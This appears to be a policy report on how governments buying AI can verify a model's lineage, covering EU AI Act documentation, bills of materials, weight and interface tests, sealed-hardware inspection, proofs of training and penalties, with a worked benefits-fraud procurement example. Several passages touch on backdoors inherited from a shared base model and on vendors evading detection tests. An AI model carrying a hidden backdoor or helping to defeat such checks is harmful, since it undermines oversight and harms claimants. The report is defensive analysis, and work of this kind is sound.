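- Keep technical documentation of the model and its training, and give it to the Commission's AI Office and national authorities on request.
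- Give companies that build on the model enough information to understand what it can and can't do.
- Have a policy for complying with EU copyright law.
- Publish a summary of the training content.

The first two duties do not apply to models with a free and open-source licence, unless they pose a "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training used more than 10²⁵ operations. This exempts many of the base models that vendors are most likely to use. But the guidelines do not accept a licence as open-source if large users need extra permission, so the new Chinese licences that the House committee described would not qualify.

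Two annexes set the minimum content of the documentation. The European Commission's *Annex XII* page lists what companies building on the model receive, including its architecture, number of parameters, licence and types of training data, but has no item for a base model. Annex XI, the list for the authorities, adds the training process, computing and energy use, but also has no separate item for a base model.

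The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Transparency Chapter* (Oliver and Bommasani, 2025) fills this gap with a *Model Documentation Form* that companies can use to record everything in one place. Under "Model dependencies", developers that modified or fine-tuned other general-purpose models list the names and versions of those models, and other developers write "N/A". The form also marks who may see each answer.

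| Information about ancestry | Authorities | Companies building on the model |
|---|---|---|
| Models it was modified or fine-tuned from | Yes | Yes |
| Evidence of authenticity, such as a hash | Yes | No |
| Training process, such as whether it began from random weights | Yes | No |
| Models used to generate synthetic training data | Yes | No |
| Amount of computing used for training | Yes | No |

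The computing figure could expose some false claims. If Birch wrote "N/A" for an 8-billion-weight model but reported 10²⁰ operations, Birch could have trained it on only about 2 billion tokens, far too few to build a capable language model from scratch.

A truthful "N/A" can still leave a relationship undisclosed. If Birch distilled Cedar into a new network, it did not modify or fine-tune Cedar, so Cedar's name belongs in the answer about synthetic data, which only the authorities see. A borrowed component might also go unlisted, because the form covers only general-purpose models already on the market, and an audio encoder like the one in Naver's 8B Omni is probably not a general-purpose model by itself.

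Signing the code is voluntary. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI are among the signatories, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* Companies that don't sign have to show another way that they comply with the Act.

### When fine-tuning makes a vendor a provider

A vendor that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties only if it changes the model significantly. The Commission's guidelines set the threshold at a third of the computing used to train the original model, which for Cedar is 2.4 × 10²³ operations. Suppose Alder trains all of Cedar's weights on 2 billion tokens of claim files, while Birch continues Cedar's pre-training on 6 trillion tokens.

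| Vendor | Extra training | Operations | Share of Cedar's training | Provider of a new model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 2 billion tokens | 9.6 × 10¹⁹ | 0.013% | No |
| Birch | 6 trillion tokens | 2.88 × 10²³ | 40% | Yes |

The number of weights is the same before and after modification, so each vendor can compare training tokens. The threshold is 5 trillion tokens, a third of Cedar's 15 trillion. Few vendors will come near it. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes modifiers as becoming providers "only in exceptional circumstances". Cursor might be one of the exceptions, since its own training of Composer 2 used about three times as much computing as the training of Kimi K2.5. However, the Commission might not count all the computing that reinforcement learning uses.

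If Alder doesn't know how much computing was used to train Cedar and can't estimate it, the guidelines set the threshold at a third of 10²³ operations, or a third of 10²⁵ if Cedar poses a systemic risk. With the lower figure, an 8-billion-weight model would reach the threshold at about 700 billion tokens instead of 5 trillion. Alder therefore has a reason to find out about Cedar's training.

Birch has to document only its own changes. The Act's drafters expected such a company to add to the original developer's documentation, but if Cedar is exempt as open-source, that documentation may not exist. Birch's file could then describe the last 6 trillion tokens of training in detail but contain little about the first 15 trillion.

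Each company in a series can also stay below the threshold. Suppose one company trains Cedar on 4 trillion more tokens, and a second trains the result on another 4 trillion. The first adds 27% to the model's existing training and the second adds 21%, so neither becomes a provider, although together they have added more than half as much training as Cedar originally had.

Alder also becomes the provider of Cedar itself, regardless of how much training it has done, if Cedar's developer clearly excludes use in the EU and Alder builds Cedar into a product for the EU anyway.

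Shared weights also affect whether a model crosses the systemic-risk threshold. A company that starts from another model's weights has to count the computing that produced them, whereas a company that distils another model counts the computing used to generate non-public training answers but not the computing used to train that model. Fine-tuning a model that took 3 × 10²⁵ operations to train would therefore put the resulting model over the threshold, while distilling it into a much smaller network might not.

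### What applies in December 2026

In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through a law called the Digital Omnibus. It delayed the rules for high-risk systems but, as the National Law Review points out, left those for general-purpose models on their original timetable.

| Duty | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Documentation of general-purpose models released since 2 August 2025 | In force, with fines possible since 2 August 2026 |
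| Documentation of general-purpose models released earlier | Due by 2 August 2027 |
| Rules for most stand-alone high-risk systems | Delayed from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 |
| Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products | Delayed from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 |

The delay affects the benefits agency because the Act classes AI as high-risk if it helps public authorities decide who is eligible for benefits. Alder will have to document any outside pre-trained systems it used, but not until December 2027, the new date in Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* gives 2 August 2030 for high-risk systems intended for public authorities. In the original Act, the 2030 date applied to systems already on the market when the rules began, so a vendor selling a new product should not count on it.

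None of this gives an ordinary buyer access to the records. The authorities must keep what they receive confidential, and the duty to inform other companies covers those that build AI systems, not customers who use them. An agency that built its own claims tool on Cedar could qualify as a builder, but it would have no right to the documentation if Cedar were exempt.

The training summary is the exception, since anyone can read it. The Commission's template has a line for the models a product was built from and another for models that generated synthetic data. If Birch is a provider, the agency should be able to find Cedar in its summary. Alder is below the threshold, so it doesn't have to publish one.

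The AI Office can demand information, evaluate models and fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It starts with "technical compliance dialogues", so early fines over a base model missing from the documentation seem unlikely. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes a complaint channel for companies that build on a model and another for whistleblowers. An Alder engineer who knew that the company had concealed Cedar might give the authorities more useful information than any documentation form.

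### The EU's model contract clauses

An agency can get much of this information through its contract. Under the European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025), a vendor hands its technical documentation to the buyer on delivery. The documentation must describe any "recourse to pre-trained systems or tools provided by third parties", how the vendor changed them, and the licences involved.

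This wording closely follows the Act's own rules for high-risk systems, but the contract gives the buyer the answer and can do so before December 2027. The wording is also broader than the code's line on dependencies. If Birch trained a fresh network on Cedar's answers, it used a pre-trained system during development and should say so. However, the clauses don't expressly require the model's name and version, and the agency would learn little from a vague reply such as "an open-weight language model".

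Updates are another weak point. The vendor must revise its documentation at least when it makes a "substantial modification", which means an unplanned change that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. Alder could replace Cedar with another model and argue that the change did neither. The agency can prevent this dispute by stating in the contract that any change of base model counts as a substantial modification.

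The clauses also let the buyer audit the vendor once a year and after each substantial modification. The auditor can interview staff and visit the vendor's premises. The agency could use such a visit to compare Alder's weights with Cedar's, but the contract should include that right explicitly, because the clauses don't mention weights. The agency pays for the auditor and normally covers the vendor's reasonable costs, but it owes the vendor nothing if the audit finds a breach.

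An optional clause lets the buyer share the documentation or publish it in a register, where officials could see when two vendors use the same base model.

A lighter version of the clauses, for systems that are not high-risk, keeps the item on pre-trained systems (European Commission, 2025). The comparison in Oregon State Bar's *A resource map EU model clauses for AI procurement* shows that this version has no section on audits or registers, so a buyer could ask for documents but would have less power to check them.

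No agency has to use either version, and the Commission describes the high-risk clauses as a working document that does not reflect its official position. Sanchez-Graells, in *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*, called the March 2025 update "really minor" and complained that the accompanying commentary did little to explain how to put the clauses into practice. The EU clauses still give a buyer more on ancestry than the known terms of the US clause do.

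### Recording a parent in a bill of materials

Software companies have long used a software bill of materials, which CISA (2026) compares to an "ingredients list". If someone finds a flaw in a component, a customer can search its lists to see which products contain that component. An AI bill of materials extends this to models and datasets, so an agency that learned of a backdoor in Cedar could search its lists for Cedar's name.

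In May 2026, cyber agencies from the G7 countries, working with the European Commission, published minimum elements for AI bills of materials. The elements fall into seven clusters (Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Cyber Agencies Issue New SBOMs for AI Guidance*). The guidance is voluntary, but Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026) suggests that following it could help companies meet some duties under the AI Act. France's cyber agency expects the guidance to change as AI develops (ANSSI's *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence*, 2026). In July, CISA published separate guidance for software in general, *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), which replaced a US document from 2021.

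Two open formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, can record a parent model in a form that software can read. CycloneDX has a component type for machine-learning models and an optional field called "pedigree", which can hold a list of ancestors. Alder's entry might look like this, with the hashes shortened:

```json
{
  "type": "machine-learning-model",
  "name": "Alder Claims",
  "version": "2.1",
  "hashes": [{"alg": "SHA-256", "content": "7b1e..."}],
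  "pedigree": {
    "ancestors": [{
      "type": "machine-learning-model",
      "name": "Cedar",
      "version": "1.0",
      "hashes": [{"alg": "SHA-256", "content": "c94a..."}]
    }],
    "notes": "All weights fine-tuned from Cedar 1.0 on claim files."
  }
}
```

SPDX records the same fact as a relationship between two entries, in which Alder Claims 2.1 is a "descendantOf" Cedar 1.0. It can also record distillation separately from descent. The vendor lists a dataset and states that Cedar "generates" it and that Birch's model was "trainedOn" it.

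The note in Alder's entry matters because the agency can't tell from an ancestor's name alone whether Alder reused all of Cedar or a single encoder. The entry for a merged model should list every parent, ideally with the proportions.

If the pedigree is missing, Birch may have trained its model from scratch, may not know what its supplier used, or may prefer not to say. SPDX lets a vendor distinguish between stating that a model has no parent and making no statement. An agency should insist on an explicit answer, because it is much easier to hold a vendor accountable for a false statement than for a field left blank.

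### How far to trust a declared parent

A bill of materials, like a signed statement, records what the vendor chose to write and doesn't prove that it is true. Even the hash in Alder's entry only identifies a particular copy of Cedar.

The record can also break further up the chain. Suppose Alder bought its model from a supplier that had fine-tuned another company's version of Cedar. Three companies then have to name a parent before the agency can trace the product to Cedar. In the survey that Bin Adil and Aamir cite, more than 60% of models on Hugging Face documented no parentage. If each of the three companies had a 40% chance of naming its parent, independently of the others, the full chain would appear only

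0.4³ = 6.4%

of the time. That is a rough illustration, since some models in the survey may have had no parent to name and a paid supplier may keep better records than a hobbyist. But software that fills in a bill of materials from Hugging Face's fields will copy every omission.

The survey measured how complete the records are but not how accurate they are. To estimate accuracy, researchers could draw a random sample of models with a declared parent and compare each model's weights with its parent's. They would also have to test models with no declared parent against likely ancestors, because a vendor that wants to hide a model's parent will more often leave the field empty than name the wrong model.

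The European Open Source AI Index's *Solar* (2026) is an example of a more informative public record. It covers SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct, which Upstage released two years before the dispute over Solar Open. The entry names Mistral-7B-v0.1 as the base model and links to both models' weights. It also lists what is missing, including Mistral's training data and Upstage's training code, so a buyer can learn more from it than from a list of only what a vendor was willing to share.

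Even this entry leaves out how Upstage used its base model. According to its paper, Upstage stacked two overlapping copies of Mistral's 32 layers to make a 48-layer model, then trained the result further. The entry also seems to give the wrong licence for the base model. It lists Meta's community licence, but Mistral released the model under Apache 2.0. An agency that relied on the entry could worry about the wrong licence terms, though it could correct the error by following the link to Mistral's page.

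## How the methods compare and what a government should demand

A government that asks vendors for a model's lineage also needs ways to check the answer. The table compares the evidence in the nine cases. A "positive" result points to shared ancestry, except in the row on shared errors, where it points to shared failures.

| Case | Evidence | Access needed | Whose cooperation | What a positive shows | What a negative shows | Main way it fails |
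|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea's contest | Technical reports, logs, checkpoints | Training records | Vendor | Some weights came from elsewhere | Records fit separate training | Catches mostly candid vendors |
| Cursor and Rakuten | Labels, settings, licences | Public files or server replies | Nobody | A shared design, sometimes the base model | Very little | A copied design looks like copied weights |
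| Llama 2's descendants | Weights | Both models' weights | Vendor, unless the weights are public | Shared weights, but not who copied whom | Probably separate weights | The ancestor is unpublished or the vendor disguised the copy |
| Interface tests | Answers to chosen prompts | Queries | Usually nobody | A reason to examine the weights | Little | Shared training data looks like descent |
| Embedded marks | Secret questions or patterns in weights | Queries or weights | Ancestor's developer | Descent from the marked model | Little | Nobody added a mark, or the secret leaked |
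| Distillation accusations | Account records, the student's text | Teacher's logs | Teacher's developer | A company collected the answers | Little | Collection doesn't prove effect |
| Errors of 350 models | Wrong answers to the same questions | Queries and verified outcomes | Nobody beyond normal service | The systems fail together | They fail separately on these cases | Misses rare cases and backdoors |
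| US contract clause | Vendor's statements, government tests | The deployed product | Vendor | Whatever the vendor reports or a test finds | Nothing about the base model | No confirmed duty to name a base model |
| EU documentation | Standard form, bill of materials | Vendor's documents | Every company in the chain | A declared parent | Little, if the field is blank | Buyers rarely see the form, and the entry may be wrong |

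In most of these cases, a positive result is stronger evidence than a negative one. A label naming Kimi led Cursor to confirm its base model, but a missing label would not have been evidence either way. Weights and training records are the main exceptions. If a strong weight test finds no match with Cedar, the agency has fairly good evidence that Birch did not start from it, and genuine early checkpoints can support Birch's account directly.

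The false alarms about Upstage and the Pythia models both arose because the comparisons lacked a suitable control model. A single control would have exposed the mistake in each case.

The cases differ most in who holds the evidence. Anyone could read Rakuten's settings file, but only Upstage had its checkpoints, and only Anthropic had records of who had queried Claude. On its own, an agency can use little more than public files and the product's answers. It has to secure access to the rest in the contract, before a dispute gives the vendor a reason to refuse.

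No single method covers every risk a buyer might worry about. An agency that wants a second opinion most needs the error count, while one that has to enforce the DeepSeek ban needs to know the model's lineage.

### How to read a flag

Suppose 1,000 vendors deny using a particular base model, and 10% of them are concealing it. A test catches 85% of those 100 vendors and wrongly flags 2% of the other 900. These rates are illustrative, though the 85% is close to what Nikolić and colleagues measured for their interface test. There is no good estimate of how many vendors conceal a base model.

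| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conceals the base model | 85 | 15 | 100 |
| Does not | 18 | 882 | 900 |
| Total | 103 | 897 | 1,000 |

Of 103 flags, 85 are correct, or about 82.5%. Of 897 clean results, 15 miss concealment, or about 1.7%. Both percentages would change if concealment were rarer or more common.

| Share of vendors that conceal | Chance that a flag is right | Chance of concealment after a clean result |
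|---|---|---|
| 1% | 30% | 0.2% |
| 10% | 82.5% | 1.7% |
| 30% | 95% | 6.2% |

The 85% detection rate may also be too high for vendors who actively hide their base model. Nikolić and colleagues assumed that vendors would not try to evade their test, and so does *Stemma* (2026), a newer test that needs only text from the suspect model. If evasion cut detection to 40%, there would be a 6.4% chance that a vendor with a clean result was hiding its base model.

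An 82.5% chance that a flagged vendor is concealing its model's lineage gives the agency good grounds to ask for the weights, but not to accuse anyone. Suppose the agency then runs a weight test that detects 95% of related models and wrongly flags one unrelated model in 1,000. Among the 103 flagged vendors, the weight test would confirm about 81 that are concealing lineage and almost certainly no honest ones. A second interface test would add much less, because shared training data could cause false matches in both interface tests.

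A clean weight test after a flag is less conclusive. The test would clear the 18 honest vendors and about four concealers, so roughly one in five cleared vendors would be hiding something. The agency would need the training records to tell the concealers from the honest vendors.

### Demands by level of risk

The Federation of American Scientists recommends that US states match their review of AI purchases to the risk and require a fact sheet from each vendor before awarding or renewing a contract. Lineage checks also suit a risk-based approach, since examining the weights of a tool that summarises public documents would rarely be worth the money.

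| Demand | Low risk, such as summarising public documents | Medium risk, such as drafting letters from personal files | High risk, such as deciding benefits or checking another system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named lineage for every model component | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Notice when a base model changes | On the day | 30 days before | 30 days before, with access to both versions |
| Attestation with penalties | No | At signing | At signing and at each change |
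| Right to test | Live product | Live product and bare model | Live product and bare model |
| Weight access for an independent examiner | No | If other evidence raises doubt | Before award and after a change of base model |
| Retained training records | No | Logs and final hashes | Logs, checkpoints and a list of models used to make training data |

Naming the lineage takes almost no effort and makes the other checks easier. The vendor should name the base model and version for each component, and say separately whether it reused weights or trained on another model's answers. Some vendors will call this a trade secret. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) notes that the June draft of the US clause exempted trade secrets from its documentation duties. A base model's name reveals much less than the training method, so it shouldn't qualify for such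 an exemption.

Small firms have a better objection. Baker Botts gives the example of a 200-person company selling a document tool to the US Department of Veterans Affairs. Under the March draft, the company would have had to certify that its AI supplier met every term, even though its only relationship with that supplier was a click-through agreement. An agency should ask such a firm for much less. The firm's software normally has to name a model in each request, so the firm can at least report that name. If the supplier won't say what the model descends from, the firm can write "unknown" and attach the supplier's refusal. For a high-risk purchase, the agency should then treat the model as possibly related to every other system the agency uses.

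Vendors need to give notice of every change of base model, even one that improves the product, because a more accurate successor can still share an ancestor with another system. Running two versions for a month costs the vendor money, and a supplier may retire a model on its own schedule, though that schedule often leaves time. In one case that Zava describes, Anthropic gave developers 61 days' notice before retiring a Claude model on 30 November 2026. A vendor that depended on it could have spent a month choosing a replacement and still given its customers 30 days' notice. For urgent security fixes, the contract can allow same-day notice and later testing.

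The right to test should cover the bare model as well as the live product, since hidden instructions and filters can make tests through the product's interface unreliable. The queries cost little compared with the staff needed to design and interpret them. Vendors may worry that a tester could collect enough answers to distil the model. The agency can address this by agreeing to a query limit and promising not to train anything on the results.

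A vendor might offer unlimited queries to avoid showing its weights. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) suggests that more data or computing can sometimes make an audit possible when a company refuses deeper access. This approach is less promising for verifying ancestry, because extra prompts can also raise the share of an interface test's findings that are false.

### Confidential inspection of weights

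Of all the demands, vendors will most resist giving access to the weights, because anyone who copies the weights has the product. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), outsiders rarely get such access to leading models, and only at the developer's discretion. The simplest compromise is for an examiner to visit the vendor, run an agreed program and take away only the result. But the vendor controls the machine and could load a different model from the one it sells.

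Some processors can protect both sides. A trusted execution environment is a sealed area of a computer whose memory is encrypted, so that even the machine's owner can't read it. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) explains how the processor proves what it has loaded. It signs a hash of the code with a key that traces back to the manufacturer, and includes a fresh number from the person asking, so nobody can reuse an old report. An examination of Birch's model could work like this:

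1. Birch and the agency agree on the program for the weight test, including control models.
2. The processor loads the program and signs its hash. Both sides check that it is the program they agreed on.
3. Birch sends its weights in encrypted form, which only the sealed area can decrypt.
4. The program compares them with Cedar's weights and the controls. It releases the p-values and a hash of Birch's weights, and nothing else.
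5. When Birch's service starts, similar hardware hashes the weights it loads. The agency checks that this hash matches the one from the examination.

The last step stops Birch from submitting one model and selling another. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes a system that hashes the weights once at start-up and then signs a record of which model produced each answer. Compressing the model changes its hash, so the compressed copy could not normally be matched to the original. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes compressing the model inside the sealed area, which then signs a statement linking the two hashes.

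Schnabl and colleagues' prototype ran standard safety tests on a compressed Llama 3.1 8B at $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with $0.12 for the uncompressed model on an ordinary graphics processor. Most of the difference came from running the model on a general-purpose processor, and they expect that suitable graphics processors could cut the overhead to about five times. The overhead should be lower for an ancestry test, because it generates little or no text and can load one block of the model at a time.

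Companies have begun to use the approach on valuable models. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* recounts a 2024 trial by Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute that used only public stand-ins, including the old model GPT-2. In August 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) announced a pilot with its Gemini model, in which the evaluator could not see the weights and Google could not see the test prompts.

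These trials tested models' answers and did not examine where their weights came from. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* says that the underlying hardware is ready for use, but that developers still have to build and test the software for inspecting a model's internals. The first government to order an ancestry examination should therefore expect to pay for some engineering. It also has to trust the chip's manufacturer, and researchers have found attacks on several such chips.

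The comparison costs little, so most of the money would go to the examiner and the secure setting. The Federation of American Scientists puts the median value of US state AI contracts at about $1 million, so a $50,000 examination would add 5% to a contract of that size. States often adopt contracts that another state has negotiated, and they could share examinations in the same way. If the vendor is small, the buyer should pay. A vendor that rents a closed model has no weights to show, so without the developer's cooperation the agency would have to settle for the model's name.

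### Training records and proofs of training

A weight test can only compare a product with models the examiner has. Training records can show that a model was not derived from any other model, even an unpublished one. The Asia Business Daily reports that South Korea's contest put the burden of proof on the teams.

If Birch saved 1,000 checkpoints while training a model the size of Solar Open, they would take up about 205 terabytes at two bytes per weight. At $20 per terabyte a month, storage would cost roughly $4,000 a month, which is small compared with the cost of 480 chips for 90 days. An examiner who wants to resume training also needs the running averages that the training program keeps for each weight, which can make a checkpoint several times larger. Birch could save these averages only for selected checkpoints.

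The examiner can then redo the training between selected checkpoints. This idea, known as proof-of-learning, was the starting point for later work on provable training, according to *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025). If Birch had invented 10% of the 1,000 steps between checkpoints, 30 random checks would catch at least one with a probability of

1 − 0.9³⁰ ≈ 96%.

But a vendor that copied Cedar could fake a single step, in which random weights suddenly become Cedar's. Thirty random checks would include that step only 3% of the time, so the examiner should always redo the first step and any others in which the weights changed unusually fast. Redoing each step would take about two hours on the cluster Upstage planned to use. The results won't match exactly because of small rounding differences between runs, so the two sides have to agree on a tolerance beforehand.

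A government that commissions a new model, as South Korea did, could make the first step easier to check by choosing the random seed. The developer would generate the starting weights from that seed, and an examiner could regenerate them exactly. This would prove which weights training was supposed to start from, and the redone steps would test whether it did.

Vendors may object that the records expose their data. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, has worked with OpenMined to show that outsiders can examine a private training dataset without seeing its contents. Vendors also have less excuse to blame missing records on the developer of the original model, because they only have to keep records of their own training. A small firm that fine-tuned a public model for a day has few checkpoints to store.

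Cryptography may eventually replace some of this inspection. A zero-knowledge proof lets a vendor show that it did a calculation correctly without revealing the numbers involved. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) distinguishes proofs that a particular model produced an answer from proofs of each training update. It calls light forms of fine-tuning the natural starting point for training proofs, because the base stays fixed and only a small added part changes. It would therefore be much easier for Alder to prove that its product is Cedar plus a short period of training than for Birch to prove that it trained a whole model from random weights.

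*zkLLMPoT* (2026) certifies properties of the finished model instead of proving every update. This takes less computation, but it can't establish independence, since a fine-tuned copy of Cedar might have the same properties. ZkAudit, described in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), comes closer to what a buyer needs. The vendor commits to its data and weights and proves that training on the data produced the weights. An auditor can later ask for other calculations on the data and weights, which could include a comparison with Cedar.

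*A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) warns that a proof of training works only for limited models and reveals the training method, which is often a trade secret. For now, a government should ask for checkpoints in its contracts and keep proofs of full training optional.

### Penalties for false attestations

An attestation gives a vendor a reason to find out where its model came from. Under the US False Claims Act, a company that knowingly makes a false claim for government money can owe three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each claim. "Knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth, so a vendor can't protect itself by refusing to look. The Act doesn't cover honest mistakes, which should reassure small firms.

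The government already uses this law against contractors that misstate their cybersecurity. LOGZONE, a defence contractor, agreed in June 2026 to pay $507,144 to settle allegations that it had not met the security terms of its Navy contracts, according to Sidley's *DOJ Reaches $507,144 Settlement with Defense Contractor*. LOGZONE had assessed its own compliance. The National Law Review observes that this process relies almost entirely on honesty, a weakness that lineage attestations share.

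Liability for false statements can extend to subcontractors and to companies that buy a contractor's business. ComplexDiscovery reports that Swiss Automation, a parts supplier, paid $421,234 in December 2025 in what analysts called the first such cybersecurity settlement with a subcontractor. Mayer Brown (2026) describes an $8.4 million settlement in which a company that had bought a defence contractor's business inherited its liability. A company that buys Alder would therefore have a reason to check Alder's claims about Cedar. Neither settlement involved a model's origin, so it is unclear how courts would treat a false claim about lineage.

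Much would depend on whether the lie was material, meaning that it could have affected the decision to pay. The US Supreme Court held in 2016 that a contract can't settle this just by labelling a term a condition of payment. An agency weakens its own case if it keeps paying a vendor that it knows has hidden its base model. The agency should record why lineage matters to the purchase and act when it finds a false answer.

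A government also needs to back its penalties with tests. Suppose a false claim of independence earns Birch an extra $1 million, and Birch has to pay back three times that if the government proves it lied. Leaving aside the smaller penalties, lying is still profitable on average unless the chance of having to pay is above one in three. The chance is unlikely to be that high if the government never tests.

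Countries without a similar law can write the penalty into the contract. The vendor could owe the difference in price between an independent model and a derived one, plus the cost of replacing the system. The final US clause limits one such cost. According to Will, if the government ends a contract for cause, the contractor owes at most 25% of the affected order towards decommissioning.

### Buying a fraud screen and a second system to check it

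Suppose the benefits agency wants one system that flags possible fraud and another that rechecks each flag before an investigator contacts the claimant. Alder offers the first system. Birch and another company, Elm, offer competing versions of the second.

Before inviting bids, the agency decides what it means by independence. It needs the checker to catch Alder's wrongful flags, and it wants to know about any shared ancestor because both models could have inherited a backdoor from it. The agency also prepares 5,000 past claims that officials have confirmed as honest and 500 confirmed as fraudulent.

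| Check, in order | What the agency finds | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Written lineage | Alder and Elm name Cedar. Birch says it trained from scratch. | Continue. Reject any bidder that leaves the answer blank. |
| Files | Birch's model has the same dimensions as Cedar. | Ask Birch to explain, without penalty. |
| Interface test | Birch's answers resemble Cedar's more than any control's. | Require a weight examination. |
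| Weight examination | No match with Cedar. | Examine the training records, because of the earlier flag. |
| Training records | The first step starts from random weights and leads to the next checkpoint. Later checks also succeed. | Accept Birch's claim. |
| Errors on past claims | Birch clears more of Alder's wrongful flags than Elm does. | Choose Birch. |

The checks are ordered roughly from cheap to expensive, so most bidders will never need the expensive ones. Birch was trained on much the same web text as Cedar, which explains why it was flagged. If its weights had matched Cedar's, the agency should have given Birch a chance to respond, then excluded it for a false statement and referred the matter to its lawyers. Elm uses Cedar but disclosed this, so it can still compete.

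The last check uses the 600 past claims that Alder flagged, of which 200 were honest and 400 fraudulent. When the checker's result differs from Alder's, an official reads the file.

| Checker | Wrongful flags cleared, out of 200 | Correct flags confirmed, out of 400 | Files for officials to read | Honest claimants whom both systems flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elm, built on Cedar like Alder | 70 | 370 | 100 | 130 |
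| Birch, separate weights | 150 | 320 | 230 | 50 |

Birch would spare 80 more honest people an investigation than Elm would, but officials would have to read 130 more files, which is 65 hours of work at half an hour per file. That seems worthwhile for a system that accuses people of fraud, even though Elm might well be more accurate across all 5,500 claims.

Suppose instead that Birch had withdrawn, and every checker good enough to use was built on Cedar. The agency could still buy Elm's system, because it clears 70 wrongful flags, but it shouldn't count agreement between the two systems as confirmation. An official would have to read the 500 files that both systems flagged before an investigator acted on them. If the agency can't staff that work, it should use the screen on fewer claims or not buy it.

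Adding more language models to a vote may not make it more accurate. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models failed a question, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but voting gave no way to identify which one. Weaker models outvoting a stronger one may explain part of the result.

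A simple program with fixed rules might make a better second check. It could look for duplicate bank accounts or impossible dates, and would inherit nothing from Cedar. The people who write it could still overlook the same problems as the screen's designers, so the agency should test it on the same past claims.

Because both systems are based on Cedar, a flaw in Cedar could force both offline, so the agency needs a procedure for working without them. Officials should also read a random sample of the claims that Alder did not flag, because if a backdoor made Alder ignore certain frauds, those claims would never reach the checker.

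After signing the contracts, the agency saves each product's hashes and its answers to the past claims. A change by either vendor can give the products a shared ancestor, so the agency compares both again whenever one vendor gives notice of a change. If Birch later replaced its own model with a fine-tuned Cedar, officials would have to read every file that both systems flagged until the agency had repeated the error test.
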